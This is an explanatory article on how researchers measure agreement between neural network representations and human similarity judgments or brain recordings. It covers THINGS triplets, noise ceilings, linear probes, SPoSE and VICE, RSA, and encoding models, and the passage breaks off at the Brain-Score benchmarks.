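# How closely neural networks match human similarity judgments and brain activity

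## What does it mean for a network to share human similarity?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. A network and a person can give the same answer but represent the input differently. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning therefore study these internal representations, comparing which things a network treats as alike with which things people and their brains treat as alike. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment, the umbrella term for this research, as the degree to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The systems can be a network and a person, two people, two networks, or a monkey and a person.

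### Representations and closeness

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a single number to the next layer. For any one photograph, a layer produces a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, which is the layer's representation of the photograph. This list, called a vector, can be read as the coordinates of a point, so a layer with 1,000 units places every photograph in a 1,000-dimensional space. Each layer has its own space, so two photographs can lie close together in an early layer, which responds mostly to edges and colours, and far apart in a late one.

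The most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a layer has only two units, one responding to animals and the other to vehicles, and photographs of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart produce the vectors (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. Dog and cart have a cosine similarity of 15/25 = 0.6, canoe and cart 20/25 = 0.8, and dog and canoe 0. The cart and the canoe are the closest pair, so the dog is the odd one out. Doubling every number in the dog's vector would change none of these values, because cosine similarity depends only on the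 vectors' directions.

Training decides where the points end up. The weights start at random values, and at each step an algorithm compares the network's output with the correct one and adjusts each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. If the task is to label photographs, those with the same label move closer together in the late layers, because the last step can only separate classes whose points are already apart. But the labels don't determine much of the arrangement. For a photograph of a dachshund, "wolf" and "truck" are equally wrong answers because, as Muttenthaler and colleagues point out, such hard labels give zero probability to every class except the correct one. If the network still places dachshunds nearer to wolves than to trucks, that is because of the features the photographs share and which of those features helped with the task. Other kinds of training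 bring other things together, such as a photograph and its caption, or two altered copies of one photograph.

### Why it matters which similarities a learner weighs

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that there is no fact about which things are more alike until someone settles in what respect to compare them, even when the things are a dachshund, a wolf and a truck. Any two things share some property, and counting shared properties cannot show which pairs are more alike. If a property is a class of things, then in a universe of n things any two belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so all pairs come out equally alike. (With three things, each pair shares two classes: the pair itself and the whole universe.) Some properties have to count for more than others, and how much they count varies with the person and the purpose. In Goodman's example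 of baggage at an airport, a spectator notices shape and colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about owner and destination.

The small example above behaves this way. Doubling the weight of the animal unit moves the dog to (10, 0) and the cart to (6, 4), while the canoe stays at (0, 5). The dog and the cart now have a similarity of 0.83 and the canoe and the cart 0.55, so the canoe is the odd one out. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) report a real case with the same three objects. With a photograph of a deer as context, people picked the canoe as the odd one out, while a model that ignored the context picked the dog. Most networks give each photograph one fixed point, although human similarity judgments change with the situation. Reweighting the representations according to the context photograph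 improved predictions of human choices by up to 15%.

Human similarity judgments can also be asymmetric. The psychologist Amos Tversky found in the 1970s that people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this result on its own.

Goodman's argument weakens the case for measuring similarity less than his tone suggests. He allowed that where several laboratory methods give nearly the same map of, say, colours, nearness on the map may serve as a standard measure of similarity under the conditions of the experiment. But he held that such results create a measure more than they uncover one, and that they yield no constant measure for whole objects. This limit is tolerable when comparing networks with people. It means that a similarity score is specific to a task and a set of pictures, and that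 asking the same people a different question could produce a different score.

The choice of respects matters because learners use similarity to go beyond their examples. Goodman's case is a graph with a few measured points. A new point on a straight line through them would be like the earlier ones, but so would a point on any of the countless curves that also pass through them, and the data give no reason to prefer either. A network given a new photograph is in the same position. Its output depends on which training photographs the new one lies near, and so on which features the training happened to weight.

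The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, argued in *Intelligence without representation* (2002) that to recognise what people recognise, "a network must respond to the same similarities human beings do". Designers call it a success when a network extends its training to new inputs of the same type. If it makes an unexpected association, they could conclude that it failed to generalise, but they could equally well conclude that it had been using a different definition of "type" all along. Dreyfus (1992) gives the example of a network that the US army supposedly trained to spot tanks in a forest. It did well until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so it had learned to detect shadows. Dreyfus argued that people generalise alike because they share an innate brain structure, because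 their bodies make them meet things in a similar order and with similar frequency, and because similar outcomes satisfy them. A network without a body has none of this in common with us, so he thought the odds were overwhelming that it would miss the similarities we notice.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus (1992) call the tank story a legend in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, and it is probably best taken as a parable. They also give a better reason to accept the condition. Networks that agree on every training case can differ completely on new inputs, depending on their starting weights and details of the training procedure, so the examples alone do not determine how a network generalises. The claim about bodies, by contrast, is an empirical bet that the brothers first made in the 1980s, when networks were tiny and were trained on few examples. Some of what Hubert Dreyfus attributes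 to the body could perhaps reach a network through its data, since people take the photographs, write the captions and choose what is worth showing. Researchers can measure whether enough of it does.

### Human judgments and brain recordings

Researchers can inspect every number inside a network, but they have to infer a person's representations from two kinds of evidence.

One measure of human similarity is people's judgments of which things are alike. Participants rate pairs of pictures, arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together, or pick the odd one out of three. These judgments are easy to collect in large numbers, but they reflect memory and knowledge of words as well as perception, and they depend on the question asked.

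The other is brain activity while people or animals look at pictures, read or listen. For vision, most studies concentrate on the ventral stream, a chain of areas that supports object recognition in primates. It starts at the back of the brain with V1, where neurons respond to edges at particular places and angles. It continues through V2 and V4, which respond to textures and more complex shapes, to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), where many neurons respond to whole objects over a range of positions and sizes. Much of the data comes from macaque monkeys, but a 2008 experiment by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and others, which Muttenthaler and colleagues describe, is one reason to think it bears on people too. The experimenters showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys and people and found that IT had a matching similarity structure in the two species.

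Researchers have no animal to record from when they study language. The language network is a set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond strongly when a person reads or hears sentences and only weakly during tasks such as arithmetic.

Four recording methods recur in this research:

- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, with a precision of a few millimetres but a delay of several seconds.
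- Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures, outside the head and millisecond by millisecond, the magnetic fields of many neurons that are active together, and locates them only roughly.
- Electrocorticography (ECoG) measures voltages through electrodes that surgeons have placed on the surface of the brain, nearly always in patients with epilepsy.
- Electrodes inserted into the tissue itself pick up the electrical impulses of single neurons or small clusters, mostly in monkeys.

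These differences matter when comparing two studies of the same area. "IT" may refer to a few hundred neurons in a monkey, or to a block of scanner readings in a person, where each reading pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### What papers mean by human-like

In AI safety, "alignment" usually refers to a system's goals and values, and whether it pursues what people want. Representational alignment does not imply shared goals, since two people who want opposite things can still agree that a dog is more like a wolf than like a canoe. The term is not used consistently, though. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) uses "representational alignment" for checking whether a model's internal workings match a set of expectations and preferences, which is much closer to the safety sense. Muttenthaler and colleagues treat value alignment as a separate problem. They suggest that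 a human-like representational structure might make it easier to solve, but this has not been established.

"Human-like" is also ambiguous. It can refer to similarity alignment, which is agreement between a network's similarities and human similarity judgments, such as whether the network sets the canoe apart where people do.

Human similarity can also mean error-pattern agreement, which is whether a network makes the same mistakes as people (or monkeys) on a recognition task. Some papers call this behavioural alignment. Two systems can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. If a person and a network each label 90 of 100 photographs correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will on average share only one of their ten mistakes. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied two measures to human and network responses to distorted photographs.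 Error consistency measures whether both fail on the same photographs, and misclassification agreement measures whether they give the same wrong label when both fail. On undistorted photographs, the networks were typically more accurate than people, but there were too few errors to learn much from. Under moderate distortion, people agreed with one another about which photographs were hard more than any group of networks agreed with them, although several networks came close to the human level of agreement on the choice of wrong label. Under the most extreme distortion, people were guessing and hardly agreed with one another, so there was very little human error pattern for a network to match.

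Neural predictivity measures how well a network's representations predict recorded brain responses to new stimuli, usually through a fitted regression (an encoding model). *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) distinguishes this forward predictivity from reverse predictivity, which is how well the brain recordings predict the network's representations. The two can differ considerably, because a network may contain everything needed to predict the recorded neurons and also much that those neurons do not encode.

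A high score on one of these measures does not guarantee a high score on another. In principle, as Muttenthaler and colleagues note, two systems with very different representations can produce identical behaviour, just as two different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. There is also some evidence from actual networks. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compares rankings of vision models on the neural and behavioural measures of Brain-Score, a public benchmark, and on a measure built on human odd-one-out choices. Related measures, such as those for V4 or those for IT, tended to rank the models similarly, but the odd-one-out measure was the exception. The correlations varied a good deal, so this evidence is rough, but it gives little reason to expect that the network closest to human judgments will also best predict brain activity.

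## How is a network compared with human similarity judgments?

Much of this research relies on THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. These are concrete things with a name in American English, including body parts and substances such as sand. In the odd-one-out task, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three of the objects side by side and clicked on the one least like the other two. They were told to concentrate on the objects but were not told what should count as odd.

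Martin Hebart and others published the first 1.46 million responses, from 5,301 workers, in 2020. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) raised the total to 4.70 million responses from 12,340 workers. Workers were paid ten cents for each batch of 20 triplets, and the median response took 2.8 seconds. The researchers excluded about 15% of the responses they collected, which came from workers who clicked too fast, answered too repetitively or reported more than three different ages.

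The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, so even the larger dataset covers less than half a percent of them. But there are only 1.7 million pairs, and each one appears in the dataset about eight times on average, usually with a different third object.

### The noise ceiling

Most triplets in the data were answered by only one person, so the data don't show how many other people would have agreed. To measure agreement, the experimenters picked 1,000 triplets at random and collected 25 answers to each. They calculated the share of people who gave the most popular answer to each triplet, then averaged these shares to get 67.22%, give or take about one percentage point. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) treats this average as the highest accuracy any model can reach, because a model gives one answer per triplet and can do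 no better than match the most popular answer every time.

The ceiling is only 67% because many triplets have no obvious answer. Nearly everyone will pick the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but any of the three could be the odd one out among a knife, a table and a candelabra. Suppose that 24 of 25 people agree on the first triplet and that they split 10, 8 and 7 on the second. The most popular answers then have shares of 96% and 40%, which average 68%.

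How good a score is on this task depends on that ceiling and on chance, which is one third. A network that agrees with people on 50% of triplets scores about halfway between chance and the ceiling.

Hebart and colleagues note that the ceiling is slightly too high because it always uses the most common answer in the sample. If all 25 people guessed at random, the same calculation would give about 43% instead of 33%. The bias is smaller where people agree. The ceiling was stable across three sets of 1,000 triplets in the larger dataset, ranging from 67.7% to 68.9%.

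Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences between people. When workers saw the same triplet again 16 to 20 trials later, they gave the same answer 86% of the time, nearly 20 points above the agreement between different workers. Some may have remembered their earlier answer, so 86% is an upper bound on their consistency, but the gap suggests that individuals differ in ways that a model of the average person cannot capture.

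### Scoring a network on triplets

Scoring a network takes four steps:

1. The researchers feed the three photographs to the network and record the vector that a chosen layer produces for each.
2. They compute the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs.
3. They take the pair with the highest similarity as the network's closest pair.
4. The remaining image is the network's odd one out, and it counts as correct if the human picked it too.

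Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets answered correctly. It is zero-shot because the researchers use the representations without fitting anything to human data.

The choice of layer affects the result. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that early layers did worse than late ones. For networks trained to label photographs, they tried both the last layer, which gives the class scores, and the layer before it, and reported the better of the two. Reporting the better result gives those networks a small advantage, though it is hard to see which layer would have been the neutral choice.

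Accuracy also discards information. A network whose closest pair wins by 0.8 to 0.2 gets the same credit as one whose closest pair wins by 0.31 to 0.30. To keep the margin, researchers turn the three similarities into probabilities with the softmax function. If S is the table of similarities, the probability that a and b are the closest pair among i, j and k is

p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / (exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk))

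Suppose the similarities are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.2 for cat and candelabra, and 0.1 for dog and candelabra. Their exponentials are about 2.23, 1.22 and 1.11, which add up to about 4.55. The probability that cat and dog are the closest pair is 2.23/4.55, or about 0.49, and the probabilities for the other two pairs are about 0.27 and 0.24.

This is a low probability for such an easy triplet. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the formula can never give a pair more than 0.79. Plain dot products have no such limit, and they often make a network's predictions far too confident. The usual remedy is to multiply all the similarities by a constant before taking exponentials. With a constant of 5, cat and dog would get 0.93. The scaling doesn't change the order of the pairs, so accuracy stays the same.

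### The linear probe

A network may contain the features that people use but weight them differently, for instance by giving a lot of weight to the background of a photograph. A probed score allows for this. To compute it, the researchers look for a square matrix W that turns each vector x into a new vector Wx, so that the new vectors reproduce human choices as well as possible. The matrix can stretch some directions, shrink others and mix units together, but it cannot create a feature that is not already a linear combination of the units.

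With S_ij now standing for the dot product of Wx_i and Wx_j, the quantity to minimise over n triplets is

L(W) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(a, b) + λ‖W‖²

where a and b are the pair that the human left together in each triplet. The first term is small when the human choices have high probability. In the example above, a person who picks the candelabra adds −ln 0.49 = 0.72 to the sum, while a person who picks the dog, leaving cat and candelabra together, adds −ln 0.27 = 1.32. A model that always guessed would score ln 3 = 1.10. The second term adds up the squared entries of W and penalises large ones, and λ sets how heavily.

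That penalty is needed because W is so large. The last hidden layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 4,096 units, so W has nearly 17 million entries, more than ten times the number of responses in the first THINGS dataset. With that many parameters, a probe can fit the training triplets without capturing anything general about human similarity judgments.

Testing the probe on new triplets does not remove the problem if it was fitted on the same photographs. Each photograph occurs in more than 2,000 of the 1.46 million triplets, so the probe could learn a good position for each individual photograph. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore split the objects rather than the triplets. They fitted the probe on two thirds of the objects, tested it on the other third, and repeated this for three different splits. They discarded any triplet with objects from both groups, which removed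 two thirds of the data. About 433,000 triplets, or (2/3)³ of the total, fall entirely in the training group, and about 54,000, or (1/3)³, fall entirely in the test group.

Zero-shot and probed scores can rank networks differently. In the same study, AlexNet had a higher zero-shot score than one version of CLIP, a network trained on pictures with their captions (50% to 47%), but a lower score after probing (54% to 61%). The zero-shot score reflects which things the network itself places close together, while the probed score reflects how much of human similarity a simple readout could extract from it. A high probed score is weaker evidence than a high zero-shot score that the network organises objects as people do, because part of the organisation came from the human data.

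### Recovering dimensions from the choices alone

Researchers can also leave networks out altogether and look for the vectors that would best explain people's choices. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a method for this, called Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), which makes no use of the photographs. Each object gets a vector of unknown numbers. The method treats every choice as a random draw, with probabilities from the softmax of the dot products, and adjusts the numbers until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible:

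minimise −Σ ln p(a, b) + λ Σ |x_if|, with every x_if ≥ 0

Here x_if is the value of object i on dimension f. Suppose there are two dimensions, one for animals and one for metal things, and that the cat has the vector (1.2, 0), the dog (1.3, 0) and the candelabra (0, 1.5). The dot product is 1.56 for the cat and the dog and 0 for each of the other two pairs, so the probability that the cat and the dog are the closest pair is 0.70.

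The constraints make the dimensions interpretable. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so without constraints, infinitely many sets of axes would explain the choices equally well. Most of those axes would be meaningless mixtures of properties. Because no value can be negative, a shared property can only add to similarity. The penalty on the sum of the values pushes most of them to zero, so each object has only a few properties.

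Hebart and colleagues started with 90 random dimensions and deleted those on which every object had a value below 0.1. The first dataset left 49 dimensions, including some that people describe as animal-related or colourful. The larger dataset left 66, and some of the earlier dimensions split. For example, one that had mixed plants with the colour green became two. Both sets of dimensions predicted about 64% of choices on triplets outside the training data, within a few percentage points of the ceiling.

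SPoSE has some arbitrary parts, such as the cut-off of 0.1. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, proposed a Bayesian version, Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings, which estimates a mean and a standard deviation for every value. Before any data come in, VICE assumes that each value comes from a mixture of two bell curves centred on zero:

π N(0, σ²_spike) + (1 − π) N(0, σ²_slab)

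The narrow "spike" covers properties that don't apply to an object, and the wide "slab" covers those that apply to some degree. The method keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95% probability of a value above zero on it.

On the full set of 1.46 million responses, this made almost no difference to accuracy (63.8% for VICE and 63.7% for SPoSE). But VICE needed 44 dimensions on average where SPoSE needed 52, and more of its dimensions reappeared when the fit was repeated from different random starting values (87% against 81%). The gain in accuracy was larger with only 5% of the responses, where SPoSE did only slightly better than guessing and VICE did much better. The same paper applied both methods to triplets of adjectives, where the ceiling on accuracy was 60.7%, so raw accuracies from different datasets are not directly comparable.

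The number of dimensions found in human similarity judgments depends on the method and the amount of data, so it is not simply a fact about the human mind. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that extracts dimensions from a table of similarities. With 35 dimensions, it was nearly as accurate on the THINGS triplets as SPoSE was with 66 (63.97% against 64.12%).

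There is better evidence that the dimensions mean something to people. One researcher labelled all 66 dimensions by eye, which proves little, but the same researcher's labels for the earlier 49 had mostly agreed with participants' labels. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* tested this on a SPoSE model of short action videos. Twenty-one people who knew nothing about the model rated how typical videos were of each of its 28 dimensions. Similarities computed from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the model's.

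SPoSE and VICE have vectors only for pictures that were in the triplets, so they cannot replace a vision network. Researchers use them to summarize human similarity judgments, and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) still uses SPoSE for this. They also help show where a network goes wrong. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicts correctly, which raises the ceiling to 100%, and sorted them by the dimension on which each triplet's closest pair has the highest combined value. They could then score a network separately on animals, vehicles, sports equipment and so on.

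### Ratings and arrangements

The most direct way to measure similarity is to ask people for a number. In *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) asked online workers to rate pairs of photographs from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). They used six sets of 120 photographs, five of them from a single category such as animals or furniture. Each set has 7,140 pairs, and each pair received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400. Averaging the ten ratings gives a similarity score for every pair in a set, whereas a sparse sample of triplets does not cover every pair.

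With a complete table, the researchers could also use a much smaller probe, with one weight per unit in place of a full matrix:

s_ij = Σ w_k f_ik f_jk

where f_ik is the response of unit k to image i. Fitting the weights is then an ordinary regression, with a penalty on large weights.

Rating scales have two drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so ten ratings for every pair of THINGS objects would take 17 million judgments. People also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Choosing among three objects avoids the second problem because it doesn't involve a scale. The VICE paper also argues against tasks that name a reference object and ask which of several others is most like it. It speculates, plausibly it seems, that people may pick the reference's most striking feature and compare the candidates on that feature alone, which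 is harder to do when they have to consider all three pairs.

In the multi-arrangement task, a participant drags images around a computer screen until the distances between them reflect how similar they are. Moving one image changes its distance to all the others, so the task collects many judgments quickly. The screen has only two dimensions, and a good layout for animals may leave no room to separate the tools, so participants also arrange smaller subsets. The two datasets that Muttenthaler and colleagues used had 20 participants each, with 118 images in one and 144 in the other. They cover far fewer objects than THINGS, but they include a distance for every pair of images from each participant.

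Comparing tables from individual participants shows how much people agree. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, all but two of the 120 correlations between pairs of participants were significantly above zero. One outlier reported arranging the objects by shape rather than category. This person's similarities were closer to those of simple models of image features than to those of the other participants.

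### Representational similarity analysis

Ratings and arrangements produce a table of similarities, and so does a network. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two tables. For four images there are six pairs. The researchers list the six human dissimilarities and the six network dissimilarities in the same order, replace each by its rank, and compute the Spearman correlation:

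ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs. Suppose people rank the pairs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5. Four of the differences are 1 or −1 and the other two are 0, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886. Identical orders would give 1, and exactly opposite ones −1.

RSA can compare almost any two systems because it doesn't need to match units in one with anything in the other. A network with 4,096 units can be compared with a person who arranged pictures on a screen. RSA also uses ranks, so only the order of the similarities matters and the two scales can differ. Muttenthaler and colleagues used RSA to test their probe independently. They fitted the probe only on THINGS triplets, and it substantially raised the correlations on both arrangement datasets, which involved different pictures,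 different people and a different task. The probe had therefore learned something more general than how Mechanical Turk workers judge one set of photographs.

A network can correlate fairly well with human judgments just because both separate animals from everything else, even if they disagree about everything within the two groups. The arrangement study addressed this by repeating the analysis inside each category, and found that people still mostly agreed there. The pairs are also not independent. With 118 images there are 6,903 pairs, but each image appears in 117 of them, so one oddly placed image affects many pairs at once. Hebart and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling objects rather than pairs.

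RSA also doesn't show why two things are similar. Mahner and colleagues point out that a dog may lie nearer to a cow than to a car because both are alive, or because of their size or shape. Researchers can test one candidate property by building a table from it, in which living things are all alike, and correlating this with the full table. But the full table also reflects every other property, which weakens the correlation. In simulations where the true properties were known, extracting dimensions first and testing those detected the properties at noise levels where RSA missed them. The difference was greatest for properties that contribute little to overall similarity, so a null result from RSA is only weak evidence that a minor property is absent.

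### Asymmetry and context

All these methods treat similarity as something like closeness in a space. Tversky argued in 1977 that this is the wrong model, partly because of asymmetries such as the one between North Korea and China, and proposed comparing sets of features instead. If A and B are the features of a and b, then

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where f measures how much a set of features counts. The terms stand for what the two share, what only a has and what only b has. Suppose a person can think of three features that the countries share, one that only North Korea has and five that only China has, and that each feature counts as 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. The similarity of China to North Korea is 3 − 2.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

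The odd-one-out task cannot detect such an asymmetry, because picking the candelabra doesn't indicate whether the person compared the cat to the dog or the dog to the cat. Averaged ratings have only one value per pair, and the distance between two items arranged on a screen is the same in both directions. Tversky's objection therefore doesn't apply to the scores, but they measure only symmetric similarity. A network could match people on every triplet and still be wrong about comparisons in which direction matters.

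Tversky's other objection, that similarity depends on context, applies to the triplets because the third object may change which features of the other two a person notices. Hebart and colleagues therefore define the similarity of two objects as the probability that a person leaves them together, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. This is a sensible summary, but SPoSE, VICE and the linear probe go further and assume that a pair has the same similarity in every triplet. This assumption may account for some of the gap between their accuracy and the ceiling.

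Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a geometric model can fit human judgments very well if its dimensions are rescaled for each context. The context-sensitive model of Born and colleagues, which sided with people about the canoe, applies this idea to networks. It first transforms the vectors in a fixed way, like an ordinary probe, and then computes a matrix A_c from the context photograph c:

s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

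If A_c were the identity matrix, this would be plain cosine similarity, because the vectors have length 1. Other matrices strengthen some directions and weaken others. The data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a photograph surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers made each such trial into six triplets, each consisting of the two chosen photographs and one of the six others, with the central photograph as context. They tested three networks: DINOv2, which had learned from photographs without labels, SigLIP, which had learned from photographs with captions, and a vision transformer (ViT), which had learned from labelled photographs. The odd-one-out accuracies were:

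| Network | Zero-shot | Fixed transformation | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |

Context added 7 to 10 percentage points over the fixed transformation, a relative gain of 11 to 17%. It also added about 9 points for each version of the same networks that earlier training had already brought closer to human judgments.

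These gains probably overstate how much context matters in ordinary triplets. People in the experiment chose two pictures that resembled a central one. Converting their choices into odd-one-out judgments assumes that those two pictures also resemble each other, which Born and colleagues list as a limitation. Someone who sees a deer might choose a horse because it is an animal and a forest because deer live there. The fixed model was also at a disadvantage because it had no access to the central photograph, which people compared with all the others. The result does show that networks contain features that can be reweighted when the question changes. It is still unclear whether the same reweighting would help on THINGS, where the only context is the third object.

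### Whose judgments are these?

The THINGS responses come from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, who judged objects chosen to represent American English. Those who gave their age were 37 on average. The VICE paper acknowledges that the dimensions may reflect biases of this population, and that a chef might classify food differently from other people. The instructions also matter. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups judged triplets of the same 190 THINGS objects, one group by how the objects look, one by what they are and one by whether they occur together. The standard task doesn't specify a criterion, so each worker has to choose one, in under three seconds.

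The scoring then pools everyone's answers, as if all workers shared one set of similarities. A network that grouped objects by shape would lose points, even if it agreed almost perfectly with the participant who arranged them that way.

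## How is a network compared with brain recordings?

Network layers and brain recordings can't be compared directly, because nothing indicates which unit in a layer corresponds to which recording site. RSA avoids this problem by comparing tables of how dissimilar the responses to each pair of stimuli are. Most brain studies instead fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts each site's response from the network's representations, and test it on stimuli not used for fitting.

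### The encoding model

The researchers show the same pictures to the network and to an animal or person. The network's responses go into a table X, with one row per picture and one column per unit. The recordings go into a table Y, with one row per picture and one column per site. A site can be a neuron, a voxel (the small block of tissue behind one fMRI reading), or an MEG sensor at one moment after the picture appears. The model treats each site's response as a weighted sum of the units' responses, plus noise. Ridge regression chooses the matrix of weights W to

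minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights. As with the linear probe, this penalty is necessary because a layer often has more units than there are pictures.

With one unit and one site, ridge regression gives the weight w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), where x and y are the unit's and the site's responses minus their averages. If Σxy and Σx² are both 10, the weight is 1 without a penalty and 0.5 with λ = 10. If the unit's responses were ten times as large, Σx² would be 1,000 and the same penalty would shrink the weight by only 1%. Ridge regression therefore relies most on features that make the network's responses vary a lot.

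Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, used this method to compare DINOv3, a network that learns from photographs without labels, with human fMRI and MEG recordings. They tried ten values of λ between 1 and 100 million, and used five different splits of the data into training and test pictures. For the test pictures, they computed the Pearson correlation between the measured responses y and the predicted responses ŷ:

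r = Σ(y − ȳ)(ŷ − m) / √(Σ(y − ȳ)² Σ(ŷ − m)²)

where ȳ and m are the averages of y and ŷ. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the measurements, even if they are all twice too large.

The comparison gives one correlation per recording site, and the overall score depends on how researchers combine them. DINOv3's correlation with the fMRI data was 0.45 in the best voxel but 0.09 averaged across voxels. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the public benchmark of that name, took the median over the sites in an area and then the mean over the training and test splits.

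### Correcting for noise

A neuron doesn't respond identically each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Suppose that a site's true response varies between pictures with variance σ_s², and that each presentation adds independent noise with variance σ_η². Averaging n presentations divides the noise variance by n. The noise ceiling, which is the correlation between the true response and the measured average, is then

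c = √(σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_η²/n))

or, as *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) puts it, the square root of the ratio of signal variance to total variance. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, the ceiling is √(1/2) = 0.71 for four presentations and √(1/1.08) = 0.96 for fifty.

The signal variance is unknown in a real experiment, so researchers estimate the ceiling from how well repetitions agree. In the split-half method, they divide the four presentations into two pairs, average each pair and correlate the two averages. Each average has a noise variance of 2, so the expected correlation is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. This underestimates the reliability of the full average, which contains twice as many presentations. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), corrects it to 0.67/1.33 = 0.5. The square root of 0.5 is 0.71, the same ceiling as before.

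A network with a raw correlation of 0.50 at this site would get a corrected score of 0.50/0.71 = 0.71. The square of the corrected score, 0.5, is the share of the explainable variance that the network accounts for.

Leaving out the last square root is an easy mistake that makes the ceiling seem to be 0.5 and gives the network a perfect score of 0.50/0.50 = 1. In *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?*, Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) did a systematic review and found that most papers interpret split-half reliability in this way. The mistake multiplies the corrected score by 1/c, which raises it by about 41% when the ceiling c is 0.71 but only 4% when it is 0.96. It therefore matters much more for noisy scans with three or four repetitions than for monkey recordings with fifty.

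Benchmarks also differ in whether they report the correlation or its square. According to Brain-Score's *Benchmarks* documentation, a model that scores 0.8 on data with a ceiling of 0.8 gets a final score of 1. In an example from Brain-Score's installation guide, a raw correlation of 0.225 and a ceiling of 0.816 give a final score of 0.076, which is the square of their ratio, 0.276. Squaring leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged but lowers those in between, so the same result can look much worse.

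### Partial least squares

Brain-Score has mostly used a different regression, partial least squares (PLS), which replaces the units with a few weighted sums of them instead of shrinking thousands of weights. PLS first finds the sum that covaries most strongly with the recordings, subtracts what that sum accounts for, and finds the next sum in what is left. After 25 rounds, each picture has 25 numbers, and an ordinary regression predicts the recordings from them.

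Schrimpf and colleagues chose this method because standard linear regression was slow and not robust enough with so many units. They first reduced each layer to 1,000 principal components, the directions along which its responses to 1,000 photographs varied most. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, so the reduction didn't depend on the recordings.

Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, still use partial least squares (PLS) regression with 25 components. But they warn that fitting thousands of model units to each biological neuron risks overfitting and gives little insight into what the neuron does, and they repeated their comparisons with smaller sets of units. BBScore, a toolkit from Stanford, lets users choose among 21 metrics, including ridge regression, PLS and representational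 similarity analysis (RSA). Scores from different regressions are not interchangeable, even for the same network and neurons.

### What Brain-Score contains

The 2018 version of Brain-Score covered V4, IT and human behaviour. Later versions added V1 and V2. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used these five benchmarks:

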